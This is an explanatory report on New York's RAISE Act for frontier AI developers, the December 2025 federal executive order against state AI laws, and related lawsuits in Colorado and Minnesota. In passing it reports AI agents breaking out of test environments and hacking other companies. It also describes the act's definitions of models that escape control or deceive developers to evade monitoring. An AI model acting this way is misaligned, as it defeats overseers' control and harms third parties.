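# New York's RAISE Act and the federal campaign against state AI laws

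## What the New York law requires and how federal power can displace a state law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Companies that train such models must report serious incidents to the state within days. The larger companies must also publish how they guard against catastrophes and register with a state office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 19 December 2025, the legislature rewrote it over the next three months, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

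Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Donald Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold money from states that have them. How much the order can affect New York depends partly on what the act requires of companies and partly on what legal means the federal government has to block a state law.

### Who has to comply

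The amended text, on the New York State Senate's website as bill S 8828, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, each a single arithmetic calculation on a computer chip. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by training a smaller model further.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a rich company can therefore count as large. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

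The law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part in New York State". This hardly limits its reach over products sold online, since a company with all its staff in San Francisco is covered if it has some customers in Brooklyn. The law has narrow exemptions for New York's accredited colleges and universities, for their academic research on AI, and for Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state.

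### What they have to do

Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that anyone could have found elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government.

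A large frontier developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes in detail how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within thirty days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

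The RAISE Act is mostly a disclosure law and only indirectly governs how companies build AI. It sets no level of acceptable risk, and no official has to approve a model before release. Each company writes its own framework, and failing to follow it violates the law.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For the smaller ones this is little more than a label: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use, a way to get in touch. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model, will do if it contains the required information. The legislature's own findings in S 8828 concede that the major developers already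 publish frameworks voluntarily; the complaint is that the information is uneven and that not everybody provides enough of it. So for the leading companies much of the burden is probably work they were doing anyway, with the difference that a false statement now carries a penalty. (The text excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.)

Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

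A frontier developer of either size must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The act defines an incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. In the first, someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) and a person dies or is injured. In the second, a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured. In the third, a catastrophic risk comes true. The fourth kind does not require harm, but the model must deceive its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and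 in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In 2026, AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) gives these cases as the backdrop to the state's preparations. If such a break-out hurt nobody and did only modest damage, it would seem to be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer. The law might well miss some of the events that people would most expect it to cover.

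Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule the state agrees to. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Each large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, contact people and principal owners. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes hands. It must also pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. These payments are called "assessments" in the law, but they are separate from the risk assessments.

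Registration is the only requirement in the law that bars a company from doing business if it isn't met. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless its registration statement is current and it has paid its share.

### Who enforces it

Two authorities share responsibility for carrying out the law. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is a far smaller share. The fines alone are unlikely to deter any developer, but a public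 lawsuit over a false safety statement might.

The second authority is an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. The statute doesn't name the office, but the governor has since called it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It receives the incident reports and registrations, and from 2028 it must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day without a proper disclosure statement, plus any unpaid assessments. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) notes, but the law gives them no right to sue.

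A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties under the act only from large developers, so a smaller developer faces no fine under the act for failing to comply. The registration requirement also applies only to large developers.

DIGIT can also make rules and consider adding reporting requirements, so developers' duties may grow after the law takes effect. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are roughly as strict as New York's or stricter. A developer can then meet the state reporting duty by following the federal standard and sending the state copies of its reports. This makes a direct conflict over incident reporting less likely, but it doesn't cover the frameworks or registration, and it wouldn't prevent Congress from overriding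 the state law. Under a severability clause, if a court strikes down one part of the act, the rest survives, so an opponent who wanted to strike down the whole law would need an argument that applies to all of it.

### Why the December text is not the text that takes effect

When Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she had already agreed with legislators to replace it. The bill had passed in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) says it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Its maximum fines were ten times those in the final law, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra. In a memorandum issued with her signature, Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity",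 as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York routinely handles such cases with a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the bill as it stands and legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto unless California's AI safety law replaced the entire text. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a version that used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions. The second bill, S 8828, was introduced on 6 January 2026. It passed its second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White. It repeals the December text, puts a new article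 in its place, and moves the starting date from ninety days after enactment to 1 January 2027.

Commentary from that winter can mislead because some of it describes the text that Hochul signed and some describes the later version. Loring (2026) analysed the $500 million version in *New York's RAISE Act* on 2 January, four days before it was introduced.

### Getting ready for January 2027

On 21 September 2026, Hochul named Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director for the RAISE Act and DIGIT's first full-time employee. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to a Department of Financial Services announcement reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register.

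A week later, on 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. The unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and works closely with the existing Bureau of Internet and Technology (James, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, 2026). It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, but it will also handle chatbot safety, online scams and data privacy (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the same division, leads it. Hiring was still under way when James announced the unit, so both enforcers will probably start the year short of staff.

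### What can stop a state law

The White House has not softened its position. Asked about New York's preparations in September, an official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Trump's order does not ban states from enforcing their AI laws, and could not, although StateScoop describes it that way. Federal power can stop a state law, or press a state to give it up, in four ways.

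The first is a federal statute. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so a state law gives way if a federal statute expressly overrides it, if the two conflict, or if Congress has taken over the whole subject. Lawyers call this preemption.

A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only if a statute gives the agency the power to issue it. A regulation issued without that power is invalid.

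The Constitution also limits states directly, and courts can enforce those limits even if neither Congress nor a federal agency has acted. One is the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts infer from Congress's power over commerce between the states. It forbids states to discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it. Another is the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which restricts what a government can force a company to say.

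Congress can also press states to change their laws by attaching conditions to the grants it offers them. An agency that awards a grant can add conditions only as far as Congress allows. If New York refused a condition aimed at the RAISE Act, it would lose the grant money, but the law would remain fully in force.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies but not New York or OpenAI, so it cannot displace a state law by itself. The president can order the Justice Department to sue a state, but the department must still show the court that the state law violates a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or a constitutional limit. A large developer that skipped registration in January because of the order alone would still risk the penalty of $1,000 a day.

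## The executive order of 11 December 2025 and the signing eight days later

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), fills three pages. It begins with a statement of purpose and a one-sentence policy, followed by six sections of instructions to federal agencies and White House staff, and ends with standard clauses.

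### Three complaints and a policy

In section 1, Trump argues that American AI companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win a race with the country's adversaries, and he makes three complaints about state regulation. The first is that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The second is that state laws increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models. His example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he says may push models to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. The third is that some state laws apply outside the state and intrude on interstate commerce.

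The order's complaint about bias doesn't apply to the RAISE Act, which doesn't regulate the content of a model's answers. Its complaint about start-ups applies only weakly, because the act's heavier duties fall only on large companies. Its complaint about states regulating beyond their borders applies most strongly, since the act covers companies that do all their development outside New York.

Trump would prefer to work with Congress on a national standard that forbids state laws in conflict with his policy. In the meantime, the agencies are to act against "the most onerous and excessive laws". The policy, stated in Section 2, is to keep the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Trump defines neither "minimally burdensome" nor "onerous", so the officials who apply the order have a lot of discretion.

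### What the agencies have to do, and by when

Section 3 gave the attorney general thirty days, until 10 January 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. The suggested grounds for these suits are that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the attorney general's judgment.

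Under section 4, the commerce secretary had until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws (the Commerce list). It had to identify onerous laws that conflicted with the order's policy, and laws to refer to the task force. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that required AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that might compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It could also name state laws that promoted innovation.

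Section 5 required the Commerce Department to issue a notice by the same March date on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet access. States with onerous laws on the list were to become ineligible for the money left over after network building, as far as federal law allows. The section also required every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could add a condition about AI laws. Under that condition, a state without a conflicting law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already had one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant ran.

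Sections 6 and 7 concern independent regulators. Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes that Trump does not specify which companies the standard would cover or what they would have to disclose. Section 7 gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission ninety days to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The statement must explain when that ban preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

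Section 8 requires two White House advisers, David Sacks (AI and crypto) and Michael Kratsios (science and technology), to draft a legislative recommendation for a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws, but it sets no deadline. Sacks is also to be consulted on every other instruction except the broadband notice.

Much of this depends on the Commerce list. Without it, no state can lose broadband money over a listed law, and the FCC's ninety-day deadline doesn't start to run. (If Commerce had published the list on its due date, the FCC would have had until 9 June.) The task force can draw on the list "if appropriate" for its lawsuits, but it can also sue over unlisted laws. The trade commission's statement and the proposed legislation don't depend on the list.

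A law can also be listed without being found illegal. Section 4 separates onerous laws from laws worth referring to the task force, and the broadband penalty applies to the onerous ones. New York could in principle lose broadband money over a law that federal lawyers chose not to challenge.

Section 9 requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so the order gives them no new powers. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) predicted that it would have little practical effect in the short and medium term. The law firm advised companies to keep expecting states to pass and enforce AI laws.

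### How a safety disclosure law fits the text

Colorado's is the only state law that Trump names in the order. California, New York and the words "frontier" and "catastrophic" don't appear in it. The criticism of California's SB 53 was in a draft that leaked in November. The two texts are easy to confuse. DLA Piper notes that the criticism of California was removed, yet quotes the draft's wording of the policy as if it were final.

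New York gains little from not being named in the order. The legislature says in its findings, published on the New York State Senate website, that it means "to create more transparency", so section 4's clause on compelled disclosure is the most obvious basis for putting the act on the Commerce list. The clause covers only laws that may compel disclosure unconstitutionally, and whether New York's does so is disputed. The secretary could list the act without settling that question, by finding that it is onerous and conflicts with the order's policy.

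Under Section 8(b), the proposed legislation must not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. DLA Piper thinks the references to children may reflect bipartisan worry about chatbots. These exemptions limit only what Sacks and Kratsios may propose to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law without disobeying the order. There is no exemption for laws on frontier safety and catastrophic risk, such as the RAISE Act, although a last category, "other topics as shall be determined", leaves room to add one.

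On 11 December the RAISE Act was still an unsigned bill, and section 4 of the executive order covers only "existing" laws. The act became eligible for the list when Hochul signed it eight days later. Her signature also changed what a grant condition could require of New York, from a promise not to enact the act to a promise not to enforce it.

### The draft of 19 November

The draft had a blunter title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that the text was still changing. The news site Transformer published the full draft. A White House official told Broadband Breakfast that talk of unannounced orders was speculation (*Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation*, 2025). At the time, Republicans in Congress were trying to attach preemption to the annual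 defence bill. According to DLA Piper, the White House apparently paused the order during that attempt, which failed.

Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes the draft as calling SB 53 "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on pure speculation about catastrophic risk. The draft also blamed such laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that they stir up fear to get rules that suit themselves. These criticisms would apply equally well to the amended RAISE Act, which had not yet been written.

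*Rumored Trump EO*, a reader's transcription of the leaked draft, shows what the White House changed between November and December. It removed the references to California and the charge of regulatory capture, and added the complaint about state borders and the exemptions in section 8(b). It narrowed the task force's targets from state AI laws in general to those inconsistent with the policy. It also shortened the promise not to enforce from any year in which a state received the money to the grant's performance period.

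The final order keeps the draft's compelled disclosure clause and its instruction to the FCC word for word. Its language about SB 53 is milder, but it keeps nearly all the parts that could be used against a law like it.

Perhaps the White House had grown less hostile to California's approach. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported in December that some people were suggesting SB 53 as a possible national standard. But the deletion is weak evidence of this, because another deleted line was a complaint that the most restrictive states would get to "dictate national AI policy", and a White House official used nearly the same words about New York in September 2026.

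### From the order to the signature

The RAISE negotiations were in their last stage in the days before the order. On Monday 8 December, Trump and Sacks posted on social media that an order was coming within days. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that Hochul called up the bill the same day, and Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) records its delivery to her on Tuesday the 9th.

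Hochul also sent legislators her rewrite, a near copy of SB 53, that Tuesday, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and to Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*. DLA Piper dates the rewrite to 11 December and suggests that it may have been an early case of a state retreating because of the order. But the rewrite went out two days before Trump signed the order. The leaked draft and Monday's posts could still have influenced Hochul, but the dates don't show whether they did.

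On 11 December, hours before the order, Hochul signed a different AI law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025). That law makes advertisers disclose AI-generated performers. The same day, Sacks said states had more than a thousand AI bills in progress and had passed over a hundred, with a quarter of them in California, New York and Illinois (quoted in Beecher Local, *Hochul weighs AI regulations as Trump sets federal rules*, 2025). State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Bores, called the order "reckless" in a statement on the Senate's website, *Trump's Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk* (2025).

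Meanwhile, the talks in Albany were stuck. Route Fifty's sources thought Hochul would probably veto the bill if her rewrite was her final offer, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law. The two sides settled the following week, after legislators got Hochul to restore the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which she had proposed extending to fifteen days.

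At the signing on 19 December, Hochul criticised Washington for doing too little. Her statement, carried by Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), described a "unified benchmark" with California at a time when the federal government "lags behind". She was sharper on X, as quoted in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025): "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI." Neither remark mentions the order, and the passages of her approval memorandum in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) don't either; they are about the changes she had agreed with the legislature.

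Bores did mention the order, saying in the governor's press release that "we defeated Trump's" and his donors' attempt to stop the act through executive action. This was premature, since the deadlines for the task force and the Commerce list were still weeks away. Bores was also running for Congress, and the super PAC Leading the Future was already attacking him over the act in advertisements. The sponsors' own announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), omits the order and names tech lobbyists and venture capitalists as the opposition.

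Axios and City & State quote no reply from the White House in their reports of the signing. The industry's response was fairly warm. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single federal standard set by legislation, but called the pairing of New York and California a big step in the right direction. Tech:NYC (2025), the city's tech industry group, welcomed the match with California as a way to reduce "patchwork policy", which is what Trump said he was protecting companies from.

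OpenAI's position is somewhat awkward. Lapowsky reports that its president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future. The group had called the earlier version of the act just such a patchwork law.

### Defiance and the calendar

Several writers presented the signing as a response to Trump. Rubin did so most directly, in the headline *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* called the signing "defiant". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, more cautiously called it "an ostensible act of defiance".

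The governor's deadline for acting on the bill explains the signing date more simply. New York's constitution, published in the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014), gives the governor ten days to act on a bill, excluding Sundays. The bill was delivered on 9 December, so the deadline was the 19th or the 20th, depending on whether the first day counts. MultiState gives her until the end of the year, which is true of the season's bills in general, but this one was due sooner because she had already requested it. City & State's *Hochul's year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025) describes Friday the 19th as the deadline for nearly all the bills on her desk. According to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025), she approved dozens of major bills that day, including a package of prison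 reforms and a change to the rules on gas connections.

Waiting for the dispute with Washington to cool was also risky. If a governor does nothing within the ten days, the bill becomes law as if signed, unless the legislature has adjourned and so prevented its return. Andrews writes that inaction would have killed the RAISE Act at the end of the year. But *The Bill Passed*, a guide by the New York open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, says that in practice inaction kills only bills delivered after 21 December. By that account, if Hochul had done nothing, the June text would have become law without the changes she wanted.

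Hochul did control when the ten days began. New York governors call up bills when they are ready for them, and she called up this one on the day that Trump and Sacks announced the order. Reinvent Albany says governors usually leave the most contentious bills until last, and this one had been waiting since June, so the timing need not have been a deliberate challenge. *City & State*, *Axios*, *Transformer* and *The American Prospect* all had sources close to the talks, and none reported in those two weeks that the order hastened or delayed her decision.

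## The Commerce Department's list and the Justice Department's lawsuits

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) told clients in January that the RAISE Act could face a challenge from the Justice Department. By early December, neither the government nor an AI company seems to have brought one. The same is probably true of California's SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. A suit against either law would be hard to miss because it would be the first test of a frontier safety statute.

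The Justice Department has, however, taken part in two lawsuits against AI laws in other states, Colorado and Minnesota. Its filings in those cases are the best available guide to how it might challenge New York's law.

### How a suit would start

The law firm Baker Botts describes a sequence in which the Commerce Department identifies a state law and refers it to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction ordering the state to stop enforcing the law. Trump's order also lets the task force sue over laws that aren't on the Commerce list, but many people expected the Justice Department to wait for the list. Shortly before the March deadline, Baker Botts said the task force had not yet sued anyone partly because Commerce had not made a referral, and S&P Global described the coming list as the task force's road map. The Justice Department instead entered the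 Colorado case on 24 April, when Commerce had still published nothing.

Instead of suing New York itself, the Justice Department can intervene in a company's lawsuit, which means joining it as a party and making its own claims. It can also file a statement of interest, a brief that gives the judge the government's view. The government doesn't need an injury or a legal claim to file one, because a federal statute lets the attorney general send lawyers to look after the interests of the United States in any pending case. But filing one doesn't make the government a party, and it can't win an injunction that way.

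Suing a state directly is harder. The federal government would have to show that the RAISE Act injures the United States and that it has a right to sue over the injury, and no general statute authorises it to sue a state for violating the Constitution. New York could not rely on its immunity from lawsuits, which protects a state from private companies but not from the United States. Companies get around that immunity by suing the official who enforces the law, which is why the Colorado and Minnesota cases carry the names of those states' attorneys general, Philip Weiser and Keith Ellison.

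Courts have long allowed such suits when a state law conflicts with a federal statute or interferes with federal operations. The Justice Department sued Arizona on those grounds in 2010 over an immigration law and won most of the case in the Supreme Court two years later. Whether the federal government can sue over other constitutional claims is less settled. In 2021 the Biden administration sued Texas over an abortion law, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the United States could bring the case, then dismissed it without deciding.

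*In re Debs* (1895) would give some support to a claim that the RAISE Act burdens interstate commerce. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government obtain an injunction against a rail strike, partly because of the government's responsibility for interstate commerce. But the defendants were union leaders, and New York would surely argue that the case gives the federal government no general licence to sue states whose laws it finds burdensome. A free speech claim by the government looks even weaker, because the act requires companies to publish things and requires nothing of the United States. The department would want a company as plaintiff for that argument.

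Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a law. Since a case can take years, the plaintiff usually asks for a preliminary injunction to block the law until the final judgment. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it will probably win and that without the injunction it will probably suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. The balance of hardships and the public interest must also favour it. Baker Botts called this standard demanding and expected the task force to proceed methodically, without rapid or sweeping results.

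### The task force and the missing list

Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline in Trump's order. Her memo to Justice Department employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's complaint about fifty different sets of state rules. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the memo also takes its legal grounds from the order.

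The Commerce Department's evaluation of state AI laws was due on 11 March, but Axios's *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had neither completed nor announced it. The notice on broadband money and the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement were also late. A White House official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead. The Commerce Department did not answer Axios's questions.

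The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favours free markets, wrote in June that Commerce had yet to publish the list, so the online accounts that say it came out in the spring are almost certainly wrong. Commerce may have published it since then, but more likely than not it has not, because a federal list that put named states' broadband money at risk would probably have drawn wide coverage.

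Axios suggests the agencies were delayed partly because they had to devise novel policies on a tight schedule and make them strong enough to survive in court. Meanwhile, White House staff were calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed. Such calls work only on legislators who care what the White House thinks of them, so they are less likely to work in New York, where Democrats control both houses of the legislature.

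### The request to list New York

At least two members of Congress, Republicans Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, have asked Commerce to put the RAISE Act on the list. They wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 February, with a copy to Bondi, and also asked him to list Colorado's AI law and a New York City ordinance on hiring software (Evans, 2026). They object that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator" and see "serious concerns under the Commerce Clause".

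Their description of the act is out of date. They write that it imposes "mandatory annual audits" and "broad liability provisions". The amended law requires large developers to review their own frameworks each year but doesn't require an audit, and only the attorney general can sue under it.

The footnotes explain some of this. For the text of the act, the two representatives cite print A of the Assembly bill. New York adds a letter each time sponsors amend a bill, and the legislature passed print B, so they were citing a draft older than both the version Hochul signed and the rewrite then before the legislature. Their quotation from critics comes from a coalition letter of May 2025, a month before the bill passed. They cite a press release about the state budget, also from May 2025, as their source for the signing and the act's requirements.

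So Lutnick would have been unwise to copy their summary. But their main complaint, that the act reaches beyond New York's borders, still applies after all the amendments, because the provision they quote is in the final law. If Commerce ever lists the act, that reach and the disclosure duties are likely reasons.

### Colorado

The Colorado law that Evans and Langworthy wanted listed, SB 24-205, had a different purpose from the RAISE Act. It covered AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job, and it required developers and the businesses using the systems to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado enacted it in May 2024 and later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

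Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged Colorado's AI discrimination law in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026, nearly twelve weeks before the law was to take effect. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) presents the case as a contest between developers' free speech rights and the state's rules on discrimination. The Justice Department moved to intervene on 24 April, but it relied only on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and did not take up the speech argument.

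Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, divide the department's claim into two parts. The first is that the law compels developers to discriminate. The reasoning seems to be that a developer who must prevent an unintended gap between groups has to take race or sex into account when adjusting the model. The second is that the law permits discrimination, since it exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

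Relying on the equal protection clause probably gave the Justice Department a procedural advantage. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in a pending equal protection case about race, colour, religion, sex or national origin after certifying that the case is of general public importance. The department could therefore join xAI's case without settling whether it could have sued Colorado on its own. The clause also suited the administration's politics. When the Justice Department (2026) announced the move, Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, attacked laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

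The Justice Department left out two issues that would matter for New York. Its equal protection claim was about preventing discrimination and didn't address the Colorado law's disclosure and reporting duties, the kind that make up most of the RAISE Act. The department also made no claim under the Commerce Clause, although Trump had put that ground first in his instructions to the task force. It isn't clear how large a part the task force played. The announcement includes statements from the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but doesn't mention the task force.

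A pause in enforcement followed. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Colorado replaced the law, and the court never ruled on whether the original was constitutional. The administration kept using the original law as an example after the state repealed it. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that another federal proposal in July centred on it.

Colorado was partly a victory for the federal campaign, but the state had been unhappy with its law for a long time. Evans and Langworthy recount that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and said that a federal law overriding state ones would be better. Polis called a special session in August 2025 to amend it, but legislators managed only to delay it. The lawsuit may have sped up a change he already wanted. Hochul, by contrast, got most of her changes before the RAISE Act took effect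 and has since been hiring people to carry it out.

### Minnesota

Minnesota bans websites and apps from offering technology that makes fake nude images of real people, and Fortune (2026) calls the ban the first of its kind in the country. The governor signed it on 7 May 2026, after legislators had voted 197 to 1 for it, and it was to take effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July and two days later asked for a temporary restraining order, which is a short emergency injunction. The judge denied the request on 31 July.

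According to Fortune, xAI did not contest the state's interest in banning the distribution of such images without the subject's consent. It argued that the law restricts speech too broadly. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that the law has many constitutional applications and that xAI had not shown that the unconstitutional ones outweighed them. Any company that challenged the whole RAISE Act on speech grounds could expect a similar reply.

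The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, the day before the preliminary injunction hearing. It argued that the Minnesota law reaches further than federal law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) adds that the department compared the law with federal statutes against the same kind of harm. The department also warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the industry's development, but it did not ask the judge to grant the injunction, as Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* notes.

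This was much milder than the Colorado filing. A state law isn't invalid just because it goes further than federal law. Many states set a higher minimum wage than the federal one, which they can do because Congress did not make the federal wage a maximum. Unless the department can point to a federal statute that displaces Minnesota's law, its argument looks more like a policy objection than a legal one.

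On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank denied the preliminary injunction. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". Frank also counted xAI's delay against it. The company had waited nearly three months after the signing and sued only days before the law took effect, and he reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner.

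The balance might be closer in New York. Minnesota could point to harm that had already happened. By one estimate, Grok, xAI's chatbot and image generator, produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. New York's law mainly addresses catastrophes that have not occurred. But a developer would struggle to claim severe hardship, since the leading companies already publish much of what the act requires.

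### Could someone sue before 1 January?

Federal courts hear challenges to laws that are not yet in force if the threat of enforcement is credible. The Justice Department sued Arizona over its immigration law on 6 July 2010, about three weeks before the law took effect, and a judge blocked its main provisions the day before it did. xAI also sued in Colorado and Minnesota before the laws there took effect. New York has made its threat credible enough by opening registration and setting up an enforcement unit.

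But anyone who wants the act stopped by New Year's Day has left very little time. Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March. A company that sued in mid-December would have waited more than eight months, about three times as long as xAI waited in Minnesota. Frank's decision does not bind judges in New York, but since at least *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), the federal appeals court there has treated a plaintiff's delay as a sign that the case is not urgent. The federal government would also have to explain its delay, because Bondi received a copy of the letter about the RAISE Act in February.

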